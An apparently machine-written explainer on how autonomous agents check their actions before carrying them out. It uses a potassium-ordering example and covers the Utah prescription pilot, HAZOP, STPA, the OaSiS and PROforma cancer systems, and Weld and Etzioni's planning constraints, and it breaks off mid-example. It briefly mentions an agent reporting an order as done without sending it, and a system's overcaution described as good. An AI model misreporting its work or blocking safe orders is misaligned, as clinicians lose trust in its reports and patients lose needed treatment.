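# How autonomous agents check the safety of their own actions before carrying them out in hazardous work

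## What a safety check before action involves

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, with or without a human approving each one. Some agents now take actions that can injure people, such as ordering a drug, steering a car or moving a robot near radioactive material. A pre-action check judges such an action after the agent proposes it and before the agent carries it out. The planner is the part of the agent that proposes the action. The checker, which judges it, can be a set of rules, a proof procedure, a simulation, a person or a language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text). The idea is older than language models, and designers of cancer-care software were already writing safety rules for computer-made treatment plans in the 1990s.

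Agents now do much more on their own. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 to renew a prescription for any of about 190 medicines through Doctronic, an AI service (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). By October, the state had pilots with three more companies, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Other medical agents do office work, operating hospital-record systems and insurers' websites to handle referrals and requests for coverage (Landi, *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, 2026). Epic, which makes hospital-record software, is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, 2026).

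The numbers are far larger on the roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Its service covers 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Laboratories are another setting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, covers self-driving laboratories and has a separate section on irreversible actions.

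### Plans, hazards, harm and risk

A plan is a sequence of actions that should reach a goal. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For example, a failing kidney is a hazard in a patient about to receive potassium, and the harm would be the heart stopping.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts its definitions of harm and risk from an international standard. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so the term covers both the rare reactor meltdown and the much more common car crash. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given setting, and a system counts as safe when its risk falls below that level. Under this definition, nothing is perfectly safe. A checker can make harm less frequent or less severe, but somebody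 else has to decide what level of risk is tolerable.

### A potassium order

A small medical order from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital-record system for testing agents, can illustrate most of what follows. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports that two internal-medicine physicians wrote MedAgentBench's 300 tasks and that its 100 patient profiles come from real Stanford records with the identities removed. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a later benchmark of the same type, notes that the tasks follow 10 templates. The agent reads the record with GET requests, changes it with POST requests, and has eight rounds to finish. Researchers have also used MedAgentBench for fault injection, which means planting errors to see whether a checker notices them.

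In one template the agent looks up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, orders a replacement. Laboratories report potassium in milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), a unit that counts the electric charge of the dissolved particles. The task text sets the threshold at 3.5 and prescribes 10 mEq of oral potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L below it. With K for the measured level:

dose in mEq = 10 × (3.5 − K) / 0.1

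For a patient at 3.2 the gap is 0.3, which is three steps of 0.1, so the correct order is 30 mEq.

This is a benchmark rule, not clinical advice. A real protocol, Houston Methodist's *Outpatient Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), gives 40 mEq at the same level. Unlike the benchmark's rule, it applies only to patients with recent blood results and a creatinine below 1.5 (creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail). *Don’t stop the heart*, a 2026 preprint on potassium dosing by language models, criticises the benchmark because a single rule leaves out most of what makes potassium dangerous. Clinicians also disagree about treatment. When 54 of them reviewed the preprint's 20 cases, they agreed or strongly agreed with the recommended treatment about two-thirds of the time.

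The 30 mEq order can go wrong in at least five ways.

1. The agent writes it into the wrong patient's record. The dose is right, for somebody else.
2. The dose is ten times too large, 300 mEq in place of 30, because of a slipped decimal point. For comparison, Houston Methodist's *Acute Care Electrolyte Replacement* (2026) has nurses give 60 mEq by vein, over six hours, to patients whose level is lower still.
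3. The laboratory value is stale. The patient was at 3.2 on Monday, has had potassium since, and no longer needs any.
4. The patient's kidneys are failing. Healthy kidneys clear surplus potassium, and failing ones let it accumulate. Language models have a poor record with such patients: Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, in *User Beware*, found that freely available models gave highly variable antibiotic doses for people with kidney injury, often in conflict with the published evidence.
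5. The agent reports the order as done but never sends it. The doctor moves on, and the patient goes untreated.

### Why the check comes before the action

Reviewing an action afterwards works for mistakes that can be corrected. If an agent sends a referral to the wrong clinic, a clerk can cancel it the next morning and the patient loses a day. But even a small error in a potassium dose can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm, and reviewing the order after the patient has died can only help protect future patients.

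Checking before action also matters because an agent with a faulty rule will apply it to every patient, perhaps hundreds before a reviewer opens the first file. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that agents work in long chains of steps, so a minor early error may grow into a serious action later.

The deadline for the check is the last moment when somebody can still undo the action, which may be well after the agent has done its part. An order for potassium tablets doesn't affect the patient until a nurse hands them over, so a pharmacist may have an hour to cancel it. A car turning across traffic leaves only a second or so to undo the turn.

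In its pilot, Utah is trying to work out when reviewing an action afterwards is good enough. For each group of medicines, Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 renewals before the pharmacy receives them, according to Nonalgorithmic. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and from then on the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require one. This arrangement seems defensible for a drug that a patient has taken for years without trouble, but not for starting someone on potassium.

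### Three moments of checking

Engineers can look for danger at three points: before they deploy the system, before each action, and while an action is under way.

Developers first verify the design. The traditional method is the V-model, which starts from written safety requirements and matches stages of design with stages of testing. In many industries the developer then presents a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards will keep outcomes safe. This work catches faults that would recur in every case, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose formula or a missing rule about kidneys. But as the National Academies committee stressed, the argument holds only while the system operates in conditions like those its designers considered. Earlier tests also cannot reveal a problem that arises later in a single case, such as a patient's blood result being four days old.

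The pre-action check runs once the facts of the case exist, so it can compare the patient in the order with the patient in the doctor's request, read the date on the potassium result, look for a recent creatinine result and recompute the dose. It can catch four of the five failures above. It can't catch the unsent order, because it may approve a good proposal that the agent then never sends.

Monitoring covers what happens after the agent acts. The simplest form is to read the record back and confirm that the order is there. Monitoring can also catch problems that nobody could have known about in advance, such as an unusual reaction or a faulty pump. Houston Methodist's acute-care protocol divides its 60 mEq of potassium into six hourly doses of 10 and has staff measure the level again two hours after the last. AMBOSS, a medical reference work, advises continuous heart monitoring whenever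 potassium runs into a vein faster than 10 mEq an hour. Both practices depend on the action taking time and having points where it can be stopped, as a drip does and a swallowed tablet does not. When an action is quick and can't be undone, monitoring can do little, so safety depends almost entirely on the check beforehand.

### The loop, step by step

Qi and colleagues divide an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and attach controls to each stage. The pre-action check comes between planning and acting and has its own steps.

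A safety check before action starts with a proposal that a machine can test. For a potassium order, the planner has to name the patient, drug, dose, route and time, because "top up the potassium" is too vague to check. In MedAgentBench, this means filling in the fields of a POST request.

The checker should then gather evidence from the record itself. If it relies on the planner's summary ("potassium 3.2, kidneys fine"), it repeats any mistake the planner made in reading the record. For this order, it needs the potassium level, the time of the blood draw, the creatinine level, and a list of any potassium the patient is already receiving.

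Next the agent predicts the result. By the benchmark's arithmetic, 30 mEq raises the patient's level from 3.2 to 3.5. If the patient's kidneys are failing, the same dose could raise it much higher. Predicting the result also helps the agent catch orders that are a problem only in combination. If another doctor ordered 30 mEq an hour ago, each order looks fine alone, but together they overshoot the target.

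The checker compares the evidence and the predicted result with its safety constraints, which are rules about what an action must not do or what must be done first, written precisely enough for a machine to test. If the order passes, the agent executes it. If the only fault is a dose of 300 mEq instead of 30, the planner can correct it, and the new version goes through the whole check again because a correction can introduce a new mistake. If there is no creatinine result, the agent can request the test or call a doctor. If the order is in the wrong patient's record, the agent should refuse to carry it out.

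It is hard for an agent to know when to ask for help. *Don't stop the heart* tested GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the 20 potassium cases. The model was right 45% of the time on average, and 65% with written dosing guidance, but it expressed high confidence in every response. An agent that asked for help only when its stated confidence was low would not have asked in any of these cases.

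Doctronic's service runs a version of this loop. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, and then either renews it or transfers the patient to a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the service from issuing new prescriptions, altering a treatment or handling controlled drugs, which keeps many of the hardest proposals out of the loop. Nonalgorithmic cites company data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. It is unclear from that count alone how many of the other requests a safety check stopped.

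### Misses, false alarms and what a checker can promise

A checker can fail by letting through an unsafe action (a miss) or by stopping a safe one (a false alarm). False alarms can also cause harm. Low potassium can disturb the heart, so a checker that blocks a correct order for potassium leaves the patient in danger. If it does so every day, the staff learn to ignore it.

The Utah pilot gives a rough idea of both misses and false alarms. In its first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09), the system recommended renewal and the physician disagreed. These cases may be misses, though a disagreement does not mean that a patient was injured. About three months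 into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relayed Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the risk in the disagreements up to then as minor-to-moderate at most. The physicians also worked for Doctronic. On false alarms, slides from the State of Utah describe the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". That is reasonable when caution leads to a conversation with a doctor, but the consequences may be worse on a hospital ward at night.

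In terms borrowed from logic, a checker is sound if every action it passes is safe, and complete if it passes every safe action. "Safe" here means safe under the checker's model, which consists of the facts it considers, its account of what actions do, and its safety constraints. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that stops every action is sound and one that passes every action is complete.

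Suppose a checker reads the patient's potassium level from the record, recomputes the dose with the benchmark's formula and stops any order that differs. If its model contains only the potassium level and the dose, the checker is sound and complete relative to that model. But it will pass a 30 mEq order that matches the formula even if the patient's kidneys have failed, because the model doesn't include kidney function. A proof of soundness therefore doesn't cover hazards that the model leaves out.

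Adding kidney function to the model lets the checker stop any order without a normal creatinine result from the past day. The checker then no longer passes the dangerous order, provided the results are accurate and a day is recent enough. But it also stops the order for a patient with healthy kidneys whose last test was two days ago, so it is no longer complete.

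## Writing the hazards down as rules

A checker can apply only the constraints that people have written into it, as the missing kidney rule showed. So people first list what could go wrong, and safety engineers have developed methods that make the list depend less on memory.

### Finding the hazards

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A team applies a fixed set of guide words to each step of a process, such as "no", "more", "less", "late", "reverse" and "other than". In the potassium order, "more" applied to the dose gives 300 mEq instead of 30. "Other than" applied to the patient gives the wrong record. "Reverse" gives a drug that lowers potassium, which hospitals also stock. For each deviation that could really happen, the team works out the causes, the harm and what would prevent it.

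Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recommended a short HAZOP at the start of every project to build software that advises doctors. The result would place the software in one of four risk levels. The highest level is for software whose bad advice could directly injure a patient, such as a recommendation for a drug that the patient must not have. The lowest is for software that could not plausibly hurt anybody. Software in any level above the lowest would get a full HAZOP, and the developers would then have to design against each hazard and show by testing that the design works.

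System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyzes the commands given within a system. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers (a doctor, an agent, a pump) that give commands and receive feedback, identify which commands would be unsafe, and work out how each unsafe command could come about. This suits software because accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

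A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the potassium order, the loss is the patient's injury or death, and the hazard is a potassium level that is too low or too high. An analysis might run like this:

| How the order is unsafe | What happens to the patient | Safety constraint |
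|---|---|---|
| Missing | The level is 3.2, and no order reaches the record | Report an order as done only after reading it back from the record |
| Given when it does harm | The order is for 300 mEq, is in the wrong record, or is for someone with failing kidneys | Recompute the dose, match the patient to the doctor's request, and require a recent normal creatinine |
| Wrong time or order | The agent relies on Monday's blood result, or orders an hour after another doctor did | Use only a recent result, and count potassium already ordered |
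| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A daily order runs on after the level returns to normal | Give every repeat order an end date and a blood test along the way |

The exercise identifies all five failures described earlier and one more, a daily order that nobody ends, which is easy to overlook because each dose looks correct. But the analysts need to know pharmacology to answer STPA's questions. They will write "failing kidneys" in the table only if one of them knows that kidneys clear potassium.

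The tables also grow quickly. A small system with 5 components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios leading to them, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). Some researchers therefore give the repetitive work to language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that the models were effective at working through a checklist of commands that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early.

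A language model that helps find hazards can also introduce new ones. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, a rulebook that changes between runs, a report issued with unresolved validation errors, and a system description altered to steer the analysis.

### From a hazard to a rule that a machine can test

Engineers have recently begun to use STPA on advanced AI systems themselves, but a machine could not test all the constraints they write. For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. This is a sensible aim, but a checker would need a way to measure both the safeguards and the model's capabilities.

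Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, got much closer to enforceable rules. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes, with tools to list events, change an event and send an email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the reason, although there is no attacker and no tool is faulty.

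The analysis starts from what people want from the agent. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt news of changes. Turning these values around gives the losses, which are leaked information and late notice. From the losses come two requirements in English: emails should contain only the essential details, and everyone attending should hear promptly of a change. Doshi and colleagues then turned these into rules about data and tools:

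- Event details are private to people who are not attending, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient.
- One email to each person attending must directly follow every change to an event.

The agent needs both rules because it could satisfy the secrecy rule alone by never sending an email. People translated the rules from English in this case, though language models can now do some of that work.

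A program outside the agent would enforce the rules. It would block some sequences of actions, require others, let safe ones through without asking, and ask the user about the rest. For the potassium agent, the program could block an order without a creatinine result, require a read-back after every order, allow lookups, and ask a doctor about an unusual dose.

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. This guarantee covers only the modelled tools and depends on somebody labelling the appointment as private. The team had not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's calls. They also limited the proposal to agents with one specific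 job, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an assistant that can do anything.

HAZOP seems to have been used less on language model agents. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists it among risk-management methods for systems built on language models. In slides for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers (2025) proposed adapting HAZOP and three other established methods to AI in industry.

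### RED and the cancer protocols

British researchers were turning hazards into machine-readable rules in the early 1990s. John Fox ran an AI laboratory at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) described growing public concern about expert systems, programs that reason from specialists' knowledge. There had been calls to restrict their unsupervised use in safety-critical work. Fox wanted people to be able to find out why a system had made an error, and a skilled supervisor to be able to overrule it where practical.

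Fox's laboratory then joined a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). A year into the work, Tech Monitor described it as a three-year, £1.3 million collaboration with a software company, a London university college and Lloyd's Register, which wanted to assess the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. The law firm Masons studied who could be sued if a system gave bad advice.

The cancer system, OaSiS, suggested treatment for patients in clinical trials. Each trial follows a protocol, a written plan of 30 to 50 pages, and a clinic may use as many as 40 protocols. The margin between a dose that works against the tumour and one that threatens the patient's life is usually narrow. Clinicians could change what OaSiS suggested from the protocol, so the safety rules had to check their changes as well as the system's own suggestions.

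In 1994 Hammond, Harris and colleagues, in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, described how they had arrived at the rules. They read many protocols and talked to clinical and pharmacy staff. *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), the longer account of the review, stresses the value of combining this informal study with formal logic. The same patterns of reasoning kept recurring, so the team wrote them as general rules with blanks for the drugs and their effects. They set out four in detail:

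- **Protective action.** If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, take a compatible action that helps to avoid it. Giving fluids before chemotherapy, for example, protects patients from dehydration when they vomit.
- **Warning.** If a necessary action is hazardous when someone performs it incorrectly, warn them. The drug piroxantrone has to run in slowly because of the risk of seizures.
- **Avoid aggravating a hazard.** If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, do not add something that makes the effect worse or more likely, provided there is an alternative.
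- **Avoid weakening a treatment.** Do not add something that makes a necessary treatment less effective, if the addition is unnecessary or has an alternative. Aspirin reduces the effect of interferon alfa-2a, and indomethacin does not.

The facts that fill the blanks can be specific to a single drug. For example, staff must shake medroxyprogesterone suspension well before giving it, but must not shake GM-CSF.

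The rule against aggravating a hazard is the most interesting for a checker. Suppose a patient is receiving cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, and gets an infection. Chemotherapy lowers the number of white blood cells, so infections are common and can kill. The doctor proposes gentamicin, an antibiotic. The checker tests five conditions:

1. Cisplatin is a necessary part of the plan. It is, because the protocol calls for it.
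2. Cisplatin produces a certain effect. It can damage the kidneys.
3. The effect is potentially hazardous. Kidney damage is.
4. Gentamicin aggravates the effect or makes it more likely. It does, because it is also toxic to the kidneys.
5. Gentamicin has an alternative without that effect. It does if another antibiotic treats the infection and spares the kidneys.

All five conditions hold, so the checker rejects gentamicin and the doctor needs another antibiotic. (In the same year Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, two American computer scientists, proposed building the avoidance of harm into the planner itself.)

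Under the fifth condition, the rule no longer forbids gentamicin if no other drug will treat the infection. This is reasonable, since leaving the infection untreated could be worse. But the condition also makes the checker depend on a complete list of antibiotics. If nobody has entered the safer drug, the checker finds no alternative and allows gentamicin. A cautious designer would probably prefer missing data to cause a false alarm rather than a missed hazard.

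General rules save work because adding a new drug takes only a few facts and no new rules. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, a later European project planned to use such rules, which it called "safety axioms", against unforeseeable hazards. That seems a little hopeful, because the rules can catch a combination nobody had considered only if somebody has recorded what each drug does.

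### What simple if-then rules could not express

The first version of OaSiS used Horn clauses, which are if-then rules with a single conclusion. These rules constrained a database of treatment decisions, so a new decision had to satisfy them before it could be added.

The general rule in the gentamicin example forbids the antibiotic only during cisplatin treatment, but the clinical advice is to avoid it immediately afterwards as well. The order of drugs can also matter. Doctors give taxol before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. A list of forbidden pairs cannot express this, since both drugs belong in the plan. Protocols also contain many obligations and permissions, and "if the potassium is low, give potassium" does not specify whether a nurse must give it or is merely allowed to.

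Hammond and colleagues therefore experimented with a modal logic, a logic with extra operators that qualify a statement. In their notation, *a* and *b* are actions, and *f* is an action or a property of the patient:

- [RECO]*a*: the system may recommend *a*.
- [SAFE]*a*: it is safe to carry out *a*.
- [AUTH]*a*: *a* has the necessary authorisation.
- [PREF](*a*, *b*): *a* is a better choice than *b*.
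- [OBLG]*f*: there is an obligation to do *f*, or to make *f* true.
- [*t1*, *t2*]*f*: someone takes action *f*, or property *f* is true, from time *t1* to time *t2*.

These operators let rules state separately whether an action is safe, authorised or obligatory, which a single "yes" would not distinguish. Doctronic might correctly judge a new drug safe for a patient, but its agreement with Utah does not authorise it to start patients on new drugs. A rule could make a blood test obligatory after a large dose of potassium. The gentamicin rule can now also cover the right period. If cisplatin treatment runs from *t1* to *t2*, gentamicin is unsafe from *t1* until some set time after *t2*.

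The logic also handles change. An action leads from the present state of the world to another, and the formal semantics links the present state only to permissible ones. This suits medicine, where a patient's condition can change from day to day and the treatment has to change with it.

The operators for time, safety, recommendation and authorisation mainly simplified the notation, because the team had a procedure for translating formulas that used them back into ordinary first-order logic. The operators for obligation and preference added more than that, because formulas containing them generally have no such translation.

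One unsolved type of protocol rule forbids an action only when it is taken for a particular reason. For example, doctors should not treat raised bilirubin, a substance in the blood that the liver normally clears, as a reason to reduce the dose of the chemotherapy drug etoposide. Another reason may justify the same reduction. A checker can't enforce this rule from the dose alone, because it also needs the planner's reasons.

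### An agent that records its reasons

Reasons are central to the agent design that Fox and Subrata Das presented in their book *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000). The book covers medical applications first, then safety and hazard management, and then the formal treatment. Fox (2001) explained in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* that the laboratory chose logic because its software would affect real cancer patients, and a formal foundation could offer some guarantees of quality.

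Their design is called the domino agent, and Fox set out its parts in *The CREDO stack*, a retrospective on the research. For the potassium patient, the agent begins with a belief (the level is 3.2), which raises a goal (bring it back to normal). It then lists candidate solutions, such as tablets, a drip, or another blood test first, and assembles arguments for and against each. Tablets are easy to give, but failing kidneys are an argument against giving any potassium. The agent weighs the arguments, commits to an option, turns it into a plan, and breaks the plan down into actions. New results change the agent's beliefs, and the process starts again.

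Because the agent keeps its arguments, a doctor can read why it prefers tablets, and a checker could in principle reject a forbidden reason. But treating safety as one more argument is dangerous, because several weak arguments for potassium could outweigh a strong one against it. A safety constraint should hold however convenient the tablets are.

The domino design led to a programming language, which evolved into PROforma. Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996) described PROforma as a way to write medical guidelines that a computer can execute. A guideline consists of four types of task: plans, decisions, actions, and enquiries that obtain missing information. Several features support safety directly. A protocol has conditions for starting and abandoning it, and a decision can list the information it requires. For potassium, that list would include creatinine. The 1996 asthma application also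 had two "watchdogs", which monitored the patient's record for adverse events and possible hazards.

### What the trials found

*PROforma guidelines and care pathways* (Fox, Patkar and colleagues, 2006) reviewed eight PROforma trials with quantitative results, and all eight were positive.

CAPSULE helped general practitioners choose drugs for common conditions and improved the accuracy of their decisions by about 30%. LISA advised on doses for children with leukaemia. In a test on past cases, clinicians departed from the trial protocol on 37% of occasions without it and never with it. TADS helped clinicians assess women with suspected breast cancer. Twenty-four breast clinicians made 16 potentially critical errors on paper cases without it and one with it. Retrogram advised on HIV drugs. In a test on actual patients, many more reached the target level of virus when their doctors had its advice.

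The reviewers calculated that eight positive results out of eight had a probability below 0.004 (0.5⁸) if each trial had an even chance of success. That baseline is too generous to PROforma, because the reviewers also cite a survey in which 62 of 97 studies of decision-support systems (64%) found that practitioners performed better. At that rate, the probability of eight in a row is about 0.03 (0.64⁸). This is still a good record, though the reviewers were also the developers, and disappointing trials may have gone unpublished. Wyatt (2022), a former colleague, counted 16 published studies showing clinical benefit in *Recollections of John Fox*, some of them randomised.

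The trials are less direct evidence for pre-action checks. Several measured how closely clinicians followed a guideline, which can't reveal a mistake in the guideline itself. The reported results also don't separate the effect of the safety rules from that of reminding a busy doctor what the guideline recommends. Nobody reported how many dangerous orders the watchdogs caught or how often they raised a false alarm.

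The systems also did not act alone. In *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) built one that used measurements taken at pharmacies to recommend changes in blood-pressure medication to a practitioner with prescribing authority. In a second paper, called *The CREDO stack*, Fox described a COVID-19 agent that was technically able to commit to decisions by itself, but its designers left that step to people.

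The case for some kind of help is still strong. Fox and colleagues estimated that breast cancer care involves about 65 decisions where an error could significantly affect the patient. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of error, about half of patients would be treated without an error (0.99⁶⁵ = 0.52). If the chance is 5%, fewer than 4% would.

### Why suppliers did not take up the safety work

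Companies adopted PROforma. According to Fox, a British symptom checker and a national programme for general practitioners in New Zealand used it. In 2015 the publisher Elsevier bought InferMed, one of the companies Fox had co-founded. Active safety management, in which the software checks for hazards while it runs and acts on them, was less successful.

In *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Fox called it naive to have assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care like that of drug companies. Makers of commercial tools had concentrated on winning and keeping customers, Fox said, and "safety always takes a back seat". Proving that a product is safe costs money and may show that it works less well than its maker claims. Fox also found software developers remarkably confident that the worst case would not happen, or that it would be somebody else's problem. Most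 AI researchers, in Fox's view, regarded safety as irrelevant to their scientific questions or as science fiction.

This is one person's account, without figures, but Fox had helped to found several medical AI companies and was in a position to know. There was also an economic reason. Fox and Thomson had warned in 2003 that rigorous engineering methods were difficult, needed scarce skills and could reduce the incentive to build medical products. They knew of no court case that settled who was liable for a system's bad advice. Many suppliers relied on disclaimers, although Fox and Thomson had obtained a legal opinion that these carried little weight. Suppliers therefore had to weigh the definite cost of rigorous engineering against the possibility of a lawsuit.

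Fox concluded that AI would probably need regulation similar to that of the pharmaceutical industry, but expected HAZOP and other standard techniques to be good enough for simple household and hospital robots.

### How a missing or wrong rule comes to light

People usually notice when a rule is too strict, because a doctor whose correct order is stopped will complain. A missing rule is much harder to notice, because the dangerous order appears in the log as an approval like any other. As Fox and Thomson pointed out, software can work exactly as intended and still give bad advice.

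A program can search a rule base for contradictions, redundancies and gaps. For example, if one rule covers potassium below 3.5 and another covers potassium above 3.5, the program will find that neither applies to a patient at exactly 3.5. But it can't establish that the rules are medically correct or complete, since medical knowledge changes and experts disagree about it.

An analyser like Alloy can find hazards on the designers' list that lack a rule. Suppose the designers ask for any sequence of steps in which a patient with failing kidneys receives potassium. If they have forgotten the creatinine rule, the analyser will produce such a sequence. But they can only ask about hazards they have already thought of, so the method can't find any that are missing from the list.

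Test cases that the designers invent have the same limit. Cases from real records are better because they may include a patient with a failing kidney even if no one on the team considered that possibility. A clinician who reviews the result may then notice the dangerous order and ask why the checker approved it.

After that, evidence has to come from using the system. Fox and Thomson proposed an audit trail of patient data, decisions and orders, an easy way for users to report problems, and "guardian" functions that flag unusual events and can intervene. With these, a hospital might notice that several patients had dangerously high potassium after approved orders, compare their records and find that all had a raised creatinine, rather than putting each case down to bad luck.

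People may later remove a correct rule if they forget why it exists. The US veterans' health service records the reasons for its decision-support rules when it approves them, but *A Safety Management System for Health* (2025) reports that this information is hard to find afterwards. Someone who sees only that a rule keeps blocking potassium orders because a creatinine result is missing could reasonably decide to remove it.

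## Making the planner avoid harm

An agent can check a plan against its safety constraints after finishing it or while building it. Checking a finished plan is easier to set up, because the checker doesn't depend on how the planner works. But if the plan fails the check, the agent may have to discard all of it, and the planner may repeat the mistake on its next attempt. A planner that applies the constraints as it adds each action can drop a dangerous action immediately or add whatever would make it safe.

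A checker can reject unsafe plans, but the planner still has to produce good ones. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write plans for robots and returned each plan that failed a checker to the model for another attempt. The model solved 25% of the problems, averaging 4.13 attempts per problem, and solved none in two of the four types of task. After the team trained the model on safe plans, it solved 97.5% with the same checker, averaging 1.16 attempts.

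### Two kinds of constraint

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked out how to build safety into a planner. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which ranks above the robot's duty to obey orders. One of their examples of an unsafe agent is a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Another is a program that reduces disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

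An agent could avoid such plans if it had a utility function, which scores how good or bad each state of the world is. Weld and Etzioni decided against this because the agent would then have to look for the best plan, and in the worst case examine every plan there is. Proving each action harmless in a temporal logic, a logic that describes change over time, also took too much computation. They proposed two simpler constraints on a condition C:

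- **dont-disturb(C)**: no action in the plan may make C false.
- **restore(C)**: the agent may make C false along the way, but C must be true again at the end.

For example, an agent might be forbidden to delete certain files but allowed to uncompress a file if it compresses it again afterwards.

The formal definitions compare the world during the plan with the world at the start. W₀ describes the world before the first action, Wⱼ after action j, and Wₙ after the last action. C can contain variables, such as f for any file, and Cθ is C with particular things in place of its variables. The symbol ⊨ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left, and ¬ means "not".

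A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

It satisfies restore(C), for a goal G, if for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The last part of the second formula makes an exception when the user's goal contradicts the constraint. If the user asks for an uncompressed file, the agent leaves it uncompressed. Dont-disturb has no such exception, so an agent that can free disk space only by deleting valuable files must refuse the request. Dont-disturb therefore takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over restore.

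### Why only new violations count

Suppose a constraint protects all of a user's files from being readable by others, but one file already is. An ordinary rule that every file must be unreadable by others would be broken before the agent acted. Dont-disturb only requires the agent to avoid exposing more files, so it does not have to fix the one that is already readable.

This also means that the constraints can never contradict each other. A set of ordinary rules may be impossible to satisfy, and no general procedure can always determine whether it is. But everything that dont-disturb protects is already true at the start, all at the same time. An agent that does nothing keeps it all true, so there is always at least one way to obey. Even protecting both P and ¬P is legal, and simply means that the agent may not change P. (This works only if they are separate constraints. Weld and Etzioni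 write them as one, but "P and ¬P" is never true at the start, so by their definition there would be nothing to protect.)

This approach has two drawbacks in medicine. First, doing nothing always counts as safe, even if the patient's potassium is dangerously low, so only the goal gives the agent a reason to treat. Second, a constraint does not protect a condition that is already false. If a patient's potassium is already too high, a constraint against making it too high would not stop the agent from raising it further. Designers can avoid this by constraining new orders, which do not exist at the start, rather than the patient's level.

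### The test and the four responses

Before adding an action, the planner tests each of its effects against each dont-disturb constraint to find under what conditions the effect would break it. If the constraint is "P or Q" and the action makes P false, the constraint breaks only if Q is also false, so the test returns "not Q". The test returns "false" if the effect can't break the constraint and "true" if it always does.

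Unless the result is "false", the planner has to respond in one of four ways:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can add the action, because it causes no new violation.
2. **Confront.** If the action has the harmful effect only under some condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false when the action happens. Cleaning a countertop drops crumbs on the floor unless something catches them, so the planner arranges to catch them.
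3. **Evade.** The planner makes sure that another part of the constraint remains true. In the example above, it would make Q true.
4. **Refuse.** The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Weld and Etzioni work through the case of the program that has to free disk space. Their constraint is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

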